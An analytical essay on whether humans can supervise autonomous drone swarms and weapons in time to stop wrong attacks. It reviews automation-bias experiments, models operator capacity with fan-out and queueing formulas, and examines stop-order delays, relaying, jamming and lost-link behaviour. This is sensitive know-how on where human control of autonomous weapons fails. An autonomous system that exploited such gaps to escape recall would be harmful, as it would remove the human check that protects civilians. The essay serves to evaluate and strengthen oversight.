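Vigilance, the ability to keep detecting rare signals, declines with time on watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to understand why radar operators missed submarines. In a classic experiment published in 1948, he had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed noticeably more of these double jumps after the first half hour, even though watching the dial was their only task. Sustained attention is tiring, and people who rarely see a signal come to expect none, so they want stronger evidence before they report one.

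An operator who overlooks one in four wrong actions will stop at most three in four, no matter how quickly orders reach the weapons.

In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) list monotony, fatigue, boredom and long stable periods with few critical decisions as causes of complacency. They prefer "management by consent", with a human in the loop, to "management by exception", with a human on the loop, because giving consent keeps the operator involved in the decisions. They make an exception for situations with almost no time left, which are also those where the machine's speed is most attractive. The essay offers no measurements, and Cowen and Williams work for a contractor that does human-factors engineering.

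Requiring an operator's consent also has a weakness, because someone who has approved two hundred correct recommendations may approve the next one without really looking at it.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

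Mary Cummings wrote about automation bias in time-critical decision aids in 2004. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) say that earlier research was often limited to aviation or to narrow samples, so they ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds without time pressure, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 seconds for each of the easier ones and 7 for each of the harder ones. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the algorithm or analyst as either thoroughly tested or still in training. Participants could then change their answer.

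People changed their answer 23% of the time. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to 25% for those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

Switching answers did not always show bias, however, because some of the advice was correct and participants were right to follow it. They also had good reason to want help, since in the practice rounds they had correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. The experiment is better evidence of which people follow an AI's advice than of how often that advice leads people to abandon a correct answer.

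A newer experiment separates the two. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or under and had attended university. This time they counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer by looking at the aircraft.

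The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the risk because they seem to include trials where the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the public about 18%, according to a statistical model that adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

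Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%, and conclude that training had not reduced excessive distrust. The cadet figure is doubtful. According to the paper, the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions. That would produce about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore appears to include many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

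The comparison on wrong advice is stronger, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets had higher practice scores (77% correct against 52%) and knew more about AI. They also answered three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many more people. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background but cannot remove every difference between the groups. The cadets were also volunteers and not yet officers.

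*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reports a much gloomier result. Its two experiments had 135 and 423 participants, according to the Houston Herald. According to The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI*, participants briefly saw eight target photos marked as friend or foe, then had to decide quickly whether to attack individual targets with a simulated drone strike. An AI gave a second opinion. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not that its advice was completely random. Two-thirds let it influence their decisions.

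According to UC Merced's *Study*, an account from the university where Holbrook works, participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices only about 50%. Random advice on a choice between two options is right half the time, so someone who always followed the AI would score 50%. This is hard to reconcile with a third of the participants ignoring the AI. Perhaps the 50% refers only to cases where the AI disagreed with the participant. Either way, participants had some ability to tell friend from foe at first, and lost much of that accuracy by deferring to the AI.

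They also seem to have taken the task seriously. Before the simulation, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Follow-up interviews suggested that they wanted to avoid killing innocent people.

Holbrook's participants may have deferred so much more than the cadets partly because the cadets could still check the advice. The cadets had the aircraft in front of them and a guide to its wings and tail, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of photos they had seen briefly. If that is right, someone supervising a group of weapons will resist bad advice only as long as the interface shows something to check it against and there is enough time to check.

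ARI claims that automation bias and short decision times "systematically" turn supervision into rubber-stamping. The experiments support a weaker claim. Most cadets rejected wrong advice most of the time, in a short session where they made an active choice about every aircraft. None of the three experiments tested the error of omission, in which the supervisor sees no warning and assumes that all is well. This error is more dangerous for a human on the loop, and it may get worse as the machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

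### How much training, alerts and displays help

Defenders of human supervision can reply that these are problems of design and preparation. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use incidents with Tesla cars, airliners and air-defence systems, including the Patriot, to argue that training, design and better procedures can reduce automation bias. The driving experiments measure some of the possible gains in speed.

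| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of only on a screen | 1.4 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.0 s faster |
| Any takeover warning instead of none | 0.6 s faster |
| Being able to anticipate the warning | 0.5 s faster |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.3 s slower |

Zhang and colleagues calculated these effects by comparing conditions within the same experiment, so the results are reasonably good evidence of cause and effect. The figures for sound and vibration and for anticipation each come from five or fewer experiments.

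A second or two matters when the window is 10 seconds long. Suppose the drone operator needs 7 seconds to understand the wrong turn, so that the intervention takes 10.5 seconds and just fails. If a sound alert saved 1.4 seconds, one earlier practice run saved 1.0 second, and the savings added up, the total would fall to 8.1 seconds. The operator would then succeed, but would still be too late for a 5-second window. This calculation is generous because the savings are in how soon people act, not how soon they understand.

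More basically, a machine can alert its operator only to problems it detects. A car can ask its driver to take over when it detects that lane markings are missing, but a weapon that has mistaken an ambulance for an armoured vehicle may detect nothing unusual. ARI points out that a machine-learning system working in conditions unlike its training data can produce wrong answers with full confidence, and that neither the system nor its operator can reliably flag these errors at the time. An alert for that kind of mistake has to come from an independent check, such as one that compares the target's position with a list of hospitals.

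Training can also improve judgement. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it was still in training, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. That is roughly how people should use advice. The other young people barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. For long watches, Cowen and Williams suggest regular simulated emergencies to keep operators alert, though they don't say how many errors this would prevent.

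Better displays are the hardest remedy to assess. A dashboard that shows why the software classified a vehicle as a target gives the operator something to check. Puscas supports such displays but cautions that they make the interaction more complex, which can compromise human control. An explanation also takes time to read. If an operator has 10 seconds and spends 4 reading it, 6 remain for the other steps.

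## How does the number of units change the operator's response time?

An operator watching a single drone can start dealing with a mistake as soon as the drone turns the wrong way. With ten drones, the operator may be busy with one, or looking at a different part of the map, when another turns. This adds a delay to the seconds it takes to notice the mistake, understand it and decide what to do. The length of the delay depends on how many units there are, how often each one needs a person and how long the person spends on it.

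### How many units one person can look after

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles that one person can supervise at a required level of performance. The standard estimate needs two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle keeps working well enough with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to bring it back up to standard. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain the reasoning behind the formula, which Olsen and Wood proposed in 2003. A vehicle's time divides into segments of length NT + IT, and the operator is busy for only the IT part of each. The rest of the segment is free for other vehicles, so

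*FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1*

If a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time, the operator can help four other drones during those 60 seconds, for a total of 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones. Helping all five takes 75 seconds, so the operator gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

This works only if the drones need help in strict rotation. Nehme and Cummings point out that the formula assumes requests come one at a time and the operator answers each one instantly, never sits idle while a vehicle needs attention, and never attends to the wrong vehicle. If all five drones needed help at once, the last would wait a minute and the average wait would be 30 seconds.

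Another problem with neglect time, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited*, is that it conflates how long a robot can cope alone with how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who trusts a drone too much checks it too late, while one who trusts it too little keeps checking when it is doing fine. When they tested the two most common fan-out models against people's actual performance, both gave estimates that were too high.

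### Adding the time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

*FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

A vehicle may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't realised that it needs anything. WT is the sum of these two delays. It excludes the time the operator spends working on that vehicle's own problem, which is already part of IT.

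In the example, an average wait of 15 seconds reduces the number of drones from five to three (60 ÷ 30 + 1). A wait of 45 seconds reduces it to two.

The formula is rough. It counts each second a vehicle waits as a second of the operator's work. This makes sense when the operator has overlooked the vehicle, because that second is lost. It makes less sense when the vehicle is in a queue, because the operator spends that second on another vehicle, whose interaction time is already in the sum. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, and don't claim that it is an exact prediction.

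Their experiment is more informative than the formula. Twelve people, most of them officers or cadets with some flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft took off with their targets and routes already assigned. Participants had to monitor the aircraft and change the plan when something unexpected happened. In three of the four versions of the software, they also had to arm and fire the weapons by hand. In the fourth, the software did this, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action. Each participant completed one session with 7 events that required replanning and another with 13.

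In the busier session, including the waits lowered the predicted number of vehicles by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. A fan-out of five would fall to between about three vehicles and fewer than two. The 36% drop came with the version that fired by itself, so even operators who had little to do except watch and replan were slower than assumed in the simple formula.

Most of the delay came from participants not noticing that an aircraft needed attention, which accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Some participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target, and others did nothing when one flew into a danger zone. Cummings and Mitchell counted a delay as a failure to notice only when the participant was not working on anything else, so these participants had time to deal with the problem but didn't know it was there.

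The version that gave the most advice did worst. It highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four could easily change with another dozen participants. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in all four, with no significant difference between versions.

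### When alerts form a queue

Fan-out measures how many vehicles an operator can control, not how many seconds the operator needs to step in and stop a mistake. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate that time. Nehme and Cummings describe a model in which the operator is like a single clerk at a counter. Vehicles that need help join the line and leave it when the operator has dealt with them.

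The simplest version rests on four assumptions:

- One operator handles one alert at a time, in order of arrival.
- Alerts arrive at random and independently of one another.
- Their average rate stays the same however long the line gets.
- Handling times vary at random around their average, so most are short and a few are long.

Under these assumptions,

*average time from alert to resolution = 1 / (μ − λ)*

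where μ is the number of alerts the operator can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive per second.

In an invented example, an operator needs 10 seconds per alert on average, so μ is 0.1 per second, and each unit raises an alert every 200 seconds. With ten units, λ is 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 alerts per second, and the average time to resolve an alert is 1 ÷ (0.1 − 0.05) = 20 seconds, half of it spent waiting. With eighteen units, λ is 0.09 and the average time is 1 ÷ (0.1 − 0.09) = 100 seconds, 90 of them spent waiting.

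| Units | Share of time the operator is busy | Average time from alert to resolution | Alerts that take longer than 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10.5 s | 6% |
| 5 | 25% | 13 s | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | 20 s | 22% |
| 14 | 70% | 33 s | 41% |
| 18 | 90% | 100 s | 74% |
| 19 | 95% | 200 s | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | – |

The operator clears each alert at the same speed throughout this table but has less spare time as units are added. Near the bottom, so little spare time is left that one more unit doubles the response time. At twenty units, alerts arrive as fast as the operator can clear them, so any backlog that builds up by chance tends to stay. The fan-out formula also gives twenty, since each unit takes up 10 seconds of the operator's time in every 200. A commander who used that formula to assign twenty units would have an operator who is permanently behind.

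The last column uses 30 seconds because the veto period in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment lasted that long. An operator with ten units is idle half the time, but responding to more than one alert in five would still take longer than the veto period. Cummings and Mitchell also cite research in which people's performance got significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, operators reach that threshold at fourteen units, and beyond that point the assumption that they still handle an alert in 10 seconds is probably too optimistic.

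One assumption, however, makes the model's response times longer, because it lets a unit raise a second alert while its first is still waiting. If each unit instead waits until the operator has dealt with its alert, and then raises the next one 200 seconds later on average, the average response time is about 31 seconds for eighteen units, not 100, and about 16 seconds for ten. The queue still grows as units are added, but much less sharply.

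Operators would probably respond more slowly in combat than in either version, because alerts would not be independent. A burst of jamming could set off alerts on every drone in range, and a decoy could fool several drones that share camera data. Alerts that come in clumps cause longer waits than the same number spread out at random.

A second operator sharing the queue of alerts from eighteen units would cut the average response time from 100 seconds to about 12.5, provided the two lose no time agreeing on who takes which alert. But armies want coordination software partly because it lets them use fewer people, and adding operators reduces that advantage.

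Alternatively, a single operator could deal with the most urgent alerts first. Nehme and Cummings discuss this option, which shortens the wait for urgent alerts but lengthens it for the rest. The operator or the software has to know which alerts are urgent before examining them, and an alert about a drone that has picked the wrong target may look like any other. The operator also needs time to reorient when switching to a different drone. Cummings and Mitchell expected this delay to matter but could not separate it from the rest of the interaction time, since mouse clicks don't show when someone has finished reorienting.

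### Two wrong attacks at once

Averages don't show what happens when more than one drone makes an error at once, which is the case that matters most to a supervisor. In the earlier example, a drone flying at 40 metres per second turned towards the wrong target from 400 metres away, and the operator had 10 seconds and needed 8.5. Suppose two drones do this at the same moment, each towards a different wrong target, and the operator notices both turns in a single glance.

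At 7.5 seconds, the operator decides to stop the first drone and only then can turn to the second. The order to the first drone takes effect at 8.5 seconds, as before. The operator needs 5 seconds to understand what the second drone is doing and 1 second to decide, and the order needs 1 more second to travel and take effect, which brings the total to 14.5 seconds. The second drone hits its target at 10 seconds, when the operator is halfway through working out what it is doing.

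So the operator stops only one of the two attacks, though fast enough to stop either one alone. To stop both, the operator would have to understand the second case and make a decision in 1.5 seconds instead of 6. The operator could also stop both if the second drone turned at least 4.5 seconds after the first, or started at least 580 metres from its target. With five simultaneous mistakes, the operator would still stop only one.

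This operator might have had nothing to do for the previous hour, so a low average workload doesn't guarantee a quick response. Such coincidences are more likely in a coordinated group than chance would suggest, because its members can share a mistaken label and the software may time their attacks to land together. A single order to halt the whole group would have stopped both drones, since the operator could have sent it without examining the second.

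If both drones had needed permission, the second request would have waited 6 seconds longer to be refused. The queueing model in effect assumes that requests can wait like this. A reconnaissance drone can circle until an operator is free, so a 100-second delay is only an inconvenience. But an answer to a drone on its final approach is useless if it takes longer than the remaining flight.

### The limit of about five vehicles

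Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, report a model's prediction that an operator would perform best with two to four armed drones and significantly worse with more than about five. The model combined data from human experiments with a search for the lowest-cost way to carry out a mission. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007), a book chapter from the same group, describes this approach of relating an operator's performance to mission costs.

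"Cost" here included fuel, missed targets and the delays that slow or inefficient human decisions cause. An operator with too few drones misses targets, but beyond a certain number each extra drone adds more to the cost than it saves, partly because the drones spend so much time waiting. In the type of mission studied, an attack on air defences, that number was five. It does not measure how many drones a person can stop in time.

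Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also compared the highest numbers from earlier research, all of it in simulators.

| What one operator supervised | Most vehicles handled |
|---|---|
| A small drone that the operator steered | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | 2 |
| Drones whose software proposed actions for the operator to approve (two research groups) | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences, with computer suggestions | 5 |
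| Munitions that searched an area and coordinated among themselves | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles that flew and navigated by themselves | 12 |

Operators can control more vehicles when they do less for each one. The operator with twelve cruise missiles only had to give them goals, since a missile that flies fast and never comes back leaves little time for anything more. Control of the eight search munitions depended on abilities that no operational weapon had in 2007, such as choosing among themselves which one should attack. The research groups had no common standard for success, and most relied on an expert's opinion that the operator was coping.

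This explains most of the gap between the prediction of five and the much larger numbers of recent years. Better software lengthens neglect time. If the drones in the fan-out example could go 120 seconds without attention instead of 60, one person could look after nine of them instead of five. But the operator would not deal with mistakes any faster, and would know less about each drone when one occurred.

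The cases that automation leaves to the operator may also be harder. Cummings, How and colleagues note in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that automated planners are faster than people at finding routes and allocating resources, but can be brittle and unable to respond to unexpected events. If the software handles the routine problems, the operator mostly gets the unusual ones, which take longer than average to understand.

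Larger numbers also make it harder to keep the human in the loop. Every vehicle that needs permission adds to the operator's tasks, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that this could overwhelm someone with many vehicles. In their comparison, the number of vehicles one operator could control levelled off at four or five when the operator had to approve each action. It reached 8 to 12 only when the software could go ahead with navigation or other mission decisions unless somebody objected. Cowen and Williams prefer requiring consent because it keeps the operator involved, which is a good argument when there are only a few drones but is difficult to sustain for thirty.

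Requiring operators' consent did not always keep them involved, even when they supervised only a few units. One project in the table tested four, six and eight combat drones and settled on four. Its operators got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually correct, and with more automation they attacked more things that were not targets.

### One commander and a hundred robots

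The strongest evidence on large numbers of units comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. Its final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

One swarm commander at a time directed a mix of small aircraft and ground robots through a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature model of the town. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones. The swarm had to search the town, deal with hostile forces and explosives, and find and secure a high-value target.

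The commander rarely dealt with individual vehicles. The team wrote a plan for each mission in advance, and the commander launched its phases and added orders such as "survey this building". Software picked suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles worked out their own routes. On 16 November, the plan that launched the swarm contained eight of these orders. In terms of the fan-out formula, the commander was supervising closer to eight tasks than to ninety robots, which makes the result easier to reconcile with the limit of five.

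Adams and colleagues estimated commanders' workload every five seconds using a microphone, a noise meter, and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. They classed 377 of 12,181 estimates as overload, so by this measure the commanders were overloaded about 3.1% of the time (the paper reports 3.2%).

The figure warrants caution. Both commanders were developers who had worked on the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so an ordinary soldier would probably have found the work harder. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual workload using an average from an existing model, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the work. The noise meter also kept failing. On the other hand, some of the overload may have been stress, which raises heart and breathing rates even when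 a person has little to do.

Giving orders to a hundred robots was manageable, but keeping track of what they were all doing was much harder. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch and the team tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving, overload rose to 16% of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes. The highest single estimate came when the commander was trying to find out what had happened to vehicles stuck over the launch area, and whether others were returning because they had finished or because the enemy had disabled them. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the same commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

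Recognising targets was unusually easy because printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for enemies, civilians, explosives and the high-value target. The robots identified each tag by looking up its number in a table, so a robot that read a tag correctly could not mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. The commanders therefore got little practice at catching misidentified targets, the mistakes that a supervisor of real weapons would most need to catch.

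Adams and colleagues mainly measured workload and whether the commander completed the mission. Neither measures the time needed to stop an error. A swarm could attack a wrong target and still complete its mission, and a commander with a low workload could fail to notice the mistake. To measure intervention time, researchers would have to make a vehicle do something wrong without warning and time the commander's response.

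### Keeping track of individual drones

Newer research comes closer to testing what a supervisor knows about each drone. In *FleetScape* (2026), Xu, Garcia and colleagues had six professional pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that showed the drones in a three-dimensional miniature of the site. The pilots could supervise 5 to 10 drones and still answer questions about the state of the mission and its safety. With more than 10, their workload increased and they began to wait for problems to become obvious.

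Waiting for alerts was safer in this simulation than it would be with weapons. When a pilot took manual control of one drone, the others continued on their own and could hold their position or return home if something critical happened. Six pilots are too few to establish that the limit is ten drones. However, they were professionals using an interface designed for the purpose, so less experienced operators seem unlikely to do better.

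A group can also change size during a mission, as the enemy shoots drones down or others join. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 34 people recruited online. Each participant watched 7-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flying across a map. One drone vanished two to four seconds into each clip. At the end, the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

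When the number of drones changed by only two or four between clips, accuracy hardly changed. After a small decrease, people tended to rate the clip as more demanding than people for whom the number had stayed the same, possibly because some of the effort from the earlier clip carried over. After a small increase, they rated it as no harder, or easier, than people who saw no change. With changes of eight or more, this pattern in the ratings faded, but accuracy fell when the group grew and improved when it shrank. Some participants described sudden increases as stressful or said they had panicked.

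An operator who takes over a second operator's drones in the middle of a raid might therefore be least reliable just after the handover. That is an extrapolation from a game with coloured dots, and the effects were modest. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could handle most of this monitoring, and that a real operator would spend more time giving tasks and dealing with new problems. They didn't measure response time, since everyone answered after the clip had ended, but the task does test whether a person notices that one drone among many has done something unexpected.

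### Reviewing targets

An operator can also face a queue of targets rather than drones. The Cipher Brief reported that Avengers, Ukraine's targeting platform, identified up to 12,000 enemy assets in a week. Spread evenly over day and night, that is about one every 50 seconds.

Spending five minutes on each target would take 1,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 25 people. That is a small number for an army at war, so commanders could have every target properly reviewed if they chose to assign the staff.

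A single reviewing position can fall behind even if it is staffed around the clock. By the queueing formula, a reviewer who took 30 seconds per target would clear each one an average of 74 seconds after it appeared. At 45 seconds per target, the average would rise almost sixfold, to 7 minutes. At anything over 50 seconds, the reviewer would never catch up. A reviewer who is falling behind therefore has a strong incentive to look less carefully.

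The 12,000 detections are a claimed maximum, and some may be of the same vehicle seen twice. Many of the targets also don't need an immediate response. A gun in a fixed position will probably still be there after 7 minutes, but if a truck has driven off, somebody has to find and identify it again.

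## How long does a stop order take to work, and can it make things worse?

After an operator decides to stop an attack, the order still has to reach the drone and change what it does. The earlier example allowed half a second for each step, which is a good figure for one drone with a clear radio link. In a group, the order can take much longer and can also do harm when it arrives.

### From the console to the drone

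The operator first has to enter the order correctly, and mistakes are easy to make under pressure. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), a report from Australia's transport accident investigators, reconstructs a light show over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour in July 2023. Like the drones in Intel's light show, the 500 quadcopters did not coordinate with one another, but one pilot could send an order to all of them.

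Just after take-off, the wind exceeded the aircraft's limit of 8 metres per second, and the control station began to list aircraft that were out of position. About a minute later, the pilot ordered the group to hold its position, but the order had no effect because the pilot had not selected any aircraft to receive it. A second attempt, five seconds later, reached every aircraft that was still connected. A drone flying at 40 metres per second travels 200 metres in that time. The software could also slow a pilot down when an order failed to reach some aircraft, because a warning covered the other windows and the pilot had to acknowledge it before doing anything else.

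Transmitting the signal is usually the quickest part of a stop order. Radio waves cross 20 kilometres in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so an order sent through one takes at least 0.24 seconds to arrive. The drone's video takes just as long to reach the operator, so the two trips take at least 0.48 seconds. Encryption, video compression and waiting for a free channel add to this, but measured delays for military links are hard to find in public sources.

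Some groups are deliberately slow to reach. With Swarmer's limit of one transmission a minute, an order sent at a random moment waits 30 seconds on average. The operator in the earlier example had 1.5 seconds to spare. The chance that the next transmission comes within that time is 1.5 ÷ 60, or one in forty.

The drone's software must then check that the order is genuine before accepting it, because an enemy who could forge one could switch off the whole group. Other software may have to translate the order first. Adams and colleagues explain that in DARPA's OFFSET exercise, a central dispatcher program turned the commander's orders into instructions for individual vehicles. An order can also have effects that its sender did not intend. ARI recounts that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an officer ordered Patriot missile launchers to ready status as a preparation, and the change automatically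 triggered an engagement.

Finally, the drone needs time to move off its path. If it can accelerate sideways at *a* metres per second squared, it moves *d* metres in √(2*d*/*a*) seconds. With *a* = 20, about twice the acceleration of gravity, it needs 1 second to miss by 10 metres and 2 seconds to miss by 40. In the half second from the earlier example, it would move only 2.5 metres, which might not be enough to miss an ambulance. If it has to miss by 40 metres to keep its explosion away from people, the turn uses up the operator's 1.5 spare seconds. An order to disarm the warhead might work faster, though the drone would still hit at full speed. If the drone drops unguided bombs, a stop order must take effect before release.

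### How an order spreads through the group

In some groups, the operator's radio reaches only a few drones, which pass the order on. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, distinguishes centralised groups, where a leader or central planner assigns tasks, from decentralised ones, where members coordinate among themselves. Centralised groups are slow to distribute commands and depend on their leader. Decentralised groups can continue after losing any member, but each drone decides based on local information.

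Suppose nine drones fly in a square formation, and each can hear only the drones directly beside, ahead of or behind it.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | A | B | C |
| Centre | D | E | F |
| Rear | G | H | I |

If the operator's order reaches drone A first, it takes one relay step to reach B and D, two to reach C, E and G, three to reach F and H, and four to reach I. At half a second per step, drone I receives the order 2 seconds after A and flies another 80 metres in that time. If the order enters at E instead, no drone is more than two steps away, so the longest delay falls to 1 second.

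Losing contact with E would not slow down an order that enters at A, because the order can travel around the edge of the formation. If both B and D lose contact, only A stops, and the other eight drones carry on even though six of them have working radios. An operator who sees A turn away may think that the order has worked, so the control station needs to show which drones have not confirmed it. Gaps in contact are common even in exercises. Adams and colleagues' robots needed a line of sight to a base station and periodically dropped out of contact, although the commander's interface was designed for reliable links with little delay.

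Relaying works this well only if each drone obeys the order and forwards it unchanged. In many swarm designs, the drones instead reach agreement by repeatedly changing their headings to the average of their own and their neighbours'. Suppose all nine drones are on a heading of 0 degrees and the operator tells A to turn to 90. After one round of averaging with B and D, A's heading drops to (90 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 30 degrees. If the rounds continue, all nine drones settle at about 8 degrees. Handling a stop order this way would dilute it, so the software needs to let the order override the averaging.

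A stop order relayed from drone to drone can also break the relay chain or cause a collision. If one drone stops abruptly and forwards the order half a second later, a drone ahead of it flying at 40 metres per second will have moved 20 metres further away, possibly out of range. A drone behind it at the same speed will be 20 metres closer and may collide with it. Forwarding the order before obeying it reduces both risks.

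### Stopping one drone or all of them

An operator can halt the whole group with one decision, without working out which drone is attacking what, but this stops the correct attacks too. Suppose eight interceptors are chasing incoming attack drones when one interceptor turns towards a friendly helicopter. Halting all eight saves the helicopter but lets the attack drones through to the troops below. If the eight were bombers attacking parked trucks, the halt would use some battery power and perhaps lose the advantage of surprise, but the trucks would probably still be there a minute later. An operator who has to weigh these consequences on the spot will hesitate, which uses up the time that the simpler order was supposed to save.

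The group also has to do something after it stops attacking. The Melbourne pilots had four main options.

| Order | What each aircraft does | What can go wrong when the whole group does it |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter | Holds its position and height until the next command | The aircraft may not be able to hold position in strong wind |
| Return to launch | Flies back to a point above its launch site | Aircraft without obstacle sensors are likely to collide |
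| Land | Descends where it is | There may be water or people below |
| Disarm | Switches off its motors | Every aircraft falls |

With armed drones, landing or disarming would also leave explosives on the ground. Loitering keeps the most options open, and the Melbourne pilot chose it. The aircraft received the order and switched to loiter mode, but the wind in the show area rose to more than twice their limit, and their motors could not hold them in place. Within about a minute of the order, the control station lost its connection to almost 400 aircraft, and 427 of the 500 ended up in the harbour. The ATSB attributes the losses to the wind and to the decisions that led the crew to fly in it, not to the order to loiter.

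### When the order cannot get through

Designers have to give every drone a lost-link behaviour, a programmed response for when it can no longer receive its operator's signal. The usual choices are to return, loiter or continue the mission.

A drone that returns home when it loses its link spares whatever it was about to attack, but this lets an enemy with a jammer send the group home. A drone that loiters stays available in case the link comes back, until its battery runs low and another rule has to take over. A drone that continues its mission is much harder to stop by jamming, but a human can't veto its attacks while the link is down.

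Before it can do any of these, the drone has to detect that it has lost the link. If signals normally arrive every second, a few seconds of silence are enough. If the operator transmits only once a minute, the drone can't distinguish jamming from normal silence for up to a minute, and at 40 metres per second it could fly 2.4 kilometres in that time. Drones in a group may also lose the link at different times, so that some turn back while others attack.

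The military case for autonomy is strongest when jamming cuts the link to the operator, which is also when a stop order cannot arrive. ARI accepts that case because an autonomous weapon can continue its mission without a link, while a weapon that depends on its operator becomes useless. But ARI also points out that nobody can recall the autonomous weapon, so the risk of unintended attacks and escalation is highest in this situation.

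In *Designing for Doctrine*, US Air Force captain Enloe argues for drones that navigate and avoid collisions with their own sensors, so that the group survives the loss of any member or link. He would accept less precise execution in return. He also wants the operator to be able to re-route the group in flight, which is possible only when the link works. His argument is convincing for navigation, where straying 50 metres from a route may not matter. It is weaker for the choice of target, because attacking the wrong truck is a more serious error than straying from a route.

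A possible compromise would let a jammed drone continue only against a target that a person approved before the link failed. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by ARI, notes that homing missiles already fly to their targets unaided, so a person can often still authorise the target without much delay. This would work for a bridge or a dug-in gun, but not for a column of tanks that arrives after the jamming starts.

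A stricter design would let the drone attack only if it had received renewed permission within the last few seconds, so the attack would stop whenever the renewals stopped arriving. The enemy could then protect the tanks with a jammer. Radios that are harder to jam can reduce this problem, but as long as the enemy can cut the link, designers have to choose between a drone that may abandon a correct attack and one that may carry out a wrong attack that nobody can stop.

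### Limits set before launch

A limit stored on the drone still applies when the link is down. The simplest limits cover the area, the duration of the attack and the types of target. Enloe mentions two others, a cap on fuel consumption and an order to skirt another country's airspace.

Commanders can fit a weapon's limits to the mission more closely when they set those limits themselves, as Verbruggen illustrates with two American air-defence systems. Commanders using the Navy's Aegis write rules for each new mission that restrict how the system may be used in particular situations. Patriot operators choose between preprogrammed modes, which gives them much less freedom to adapt the limits. Verbruggen expects commanders to use "playbooks" of ready-made tactics with swarms, and these have the same weakness because they reflect what the designers had in mind.

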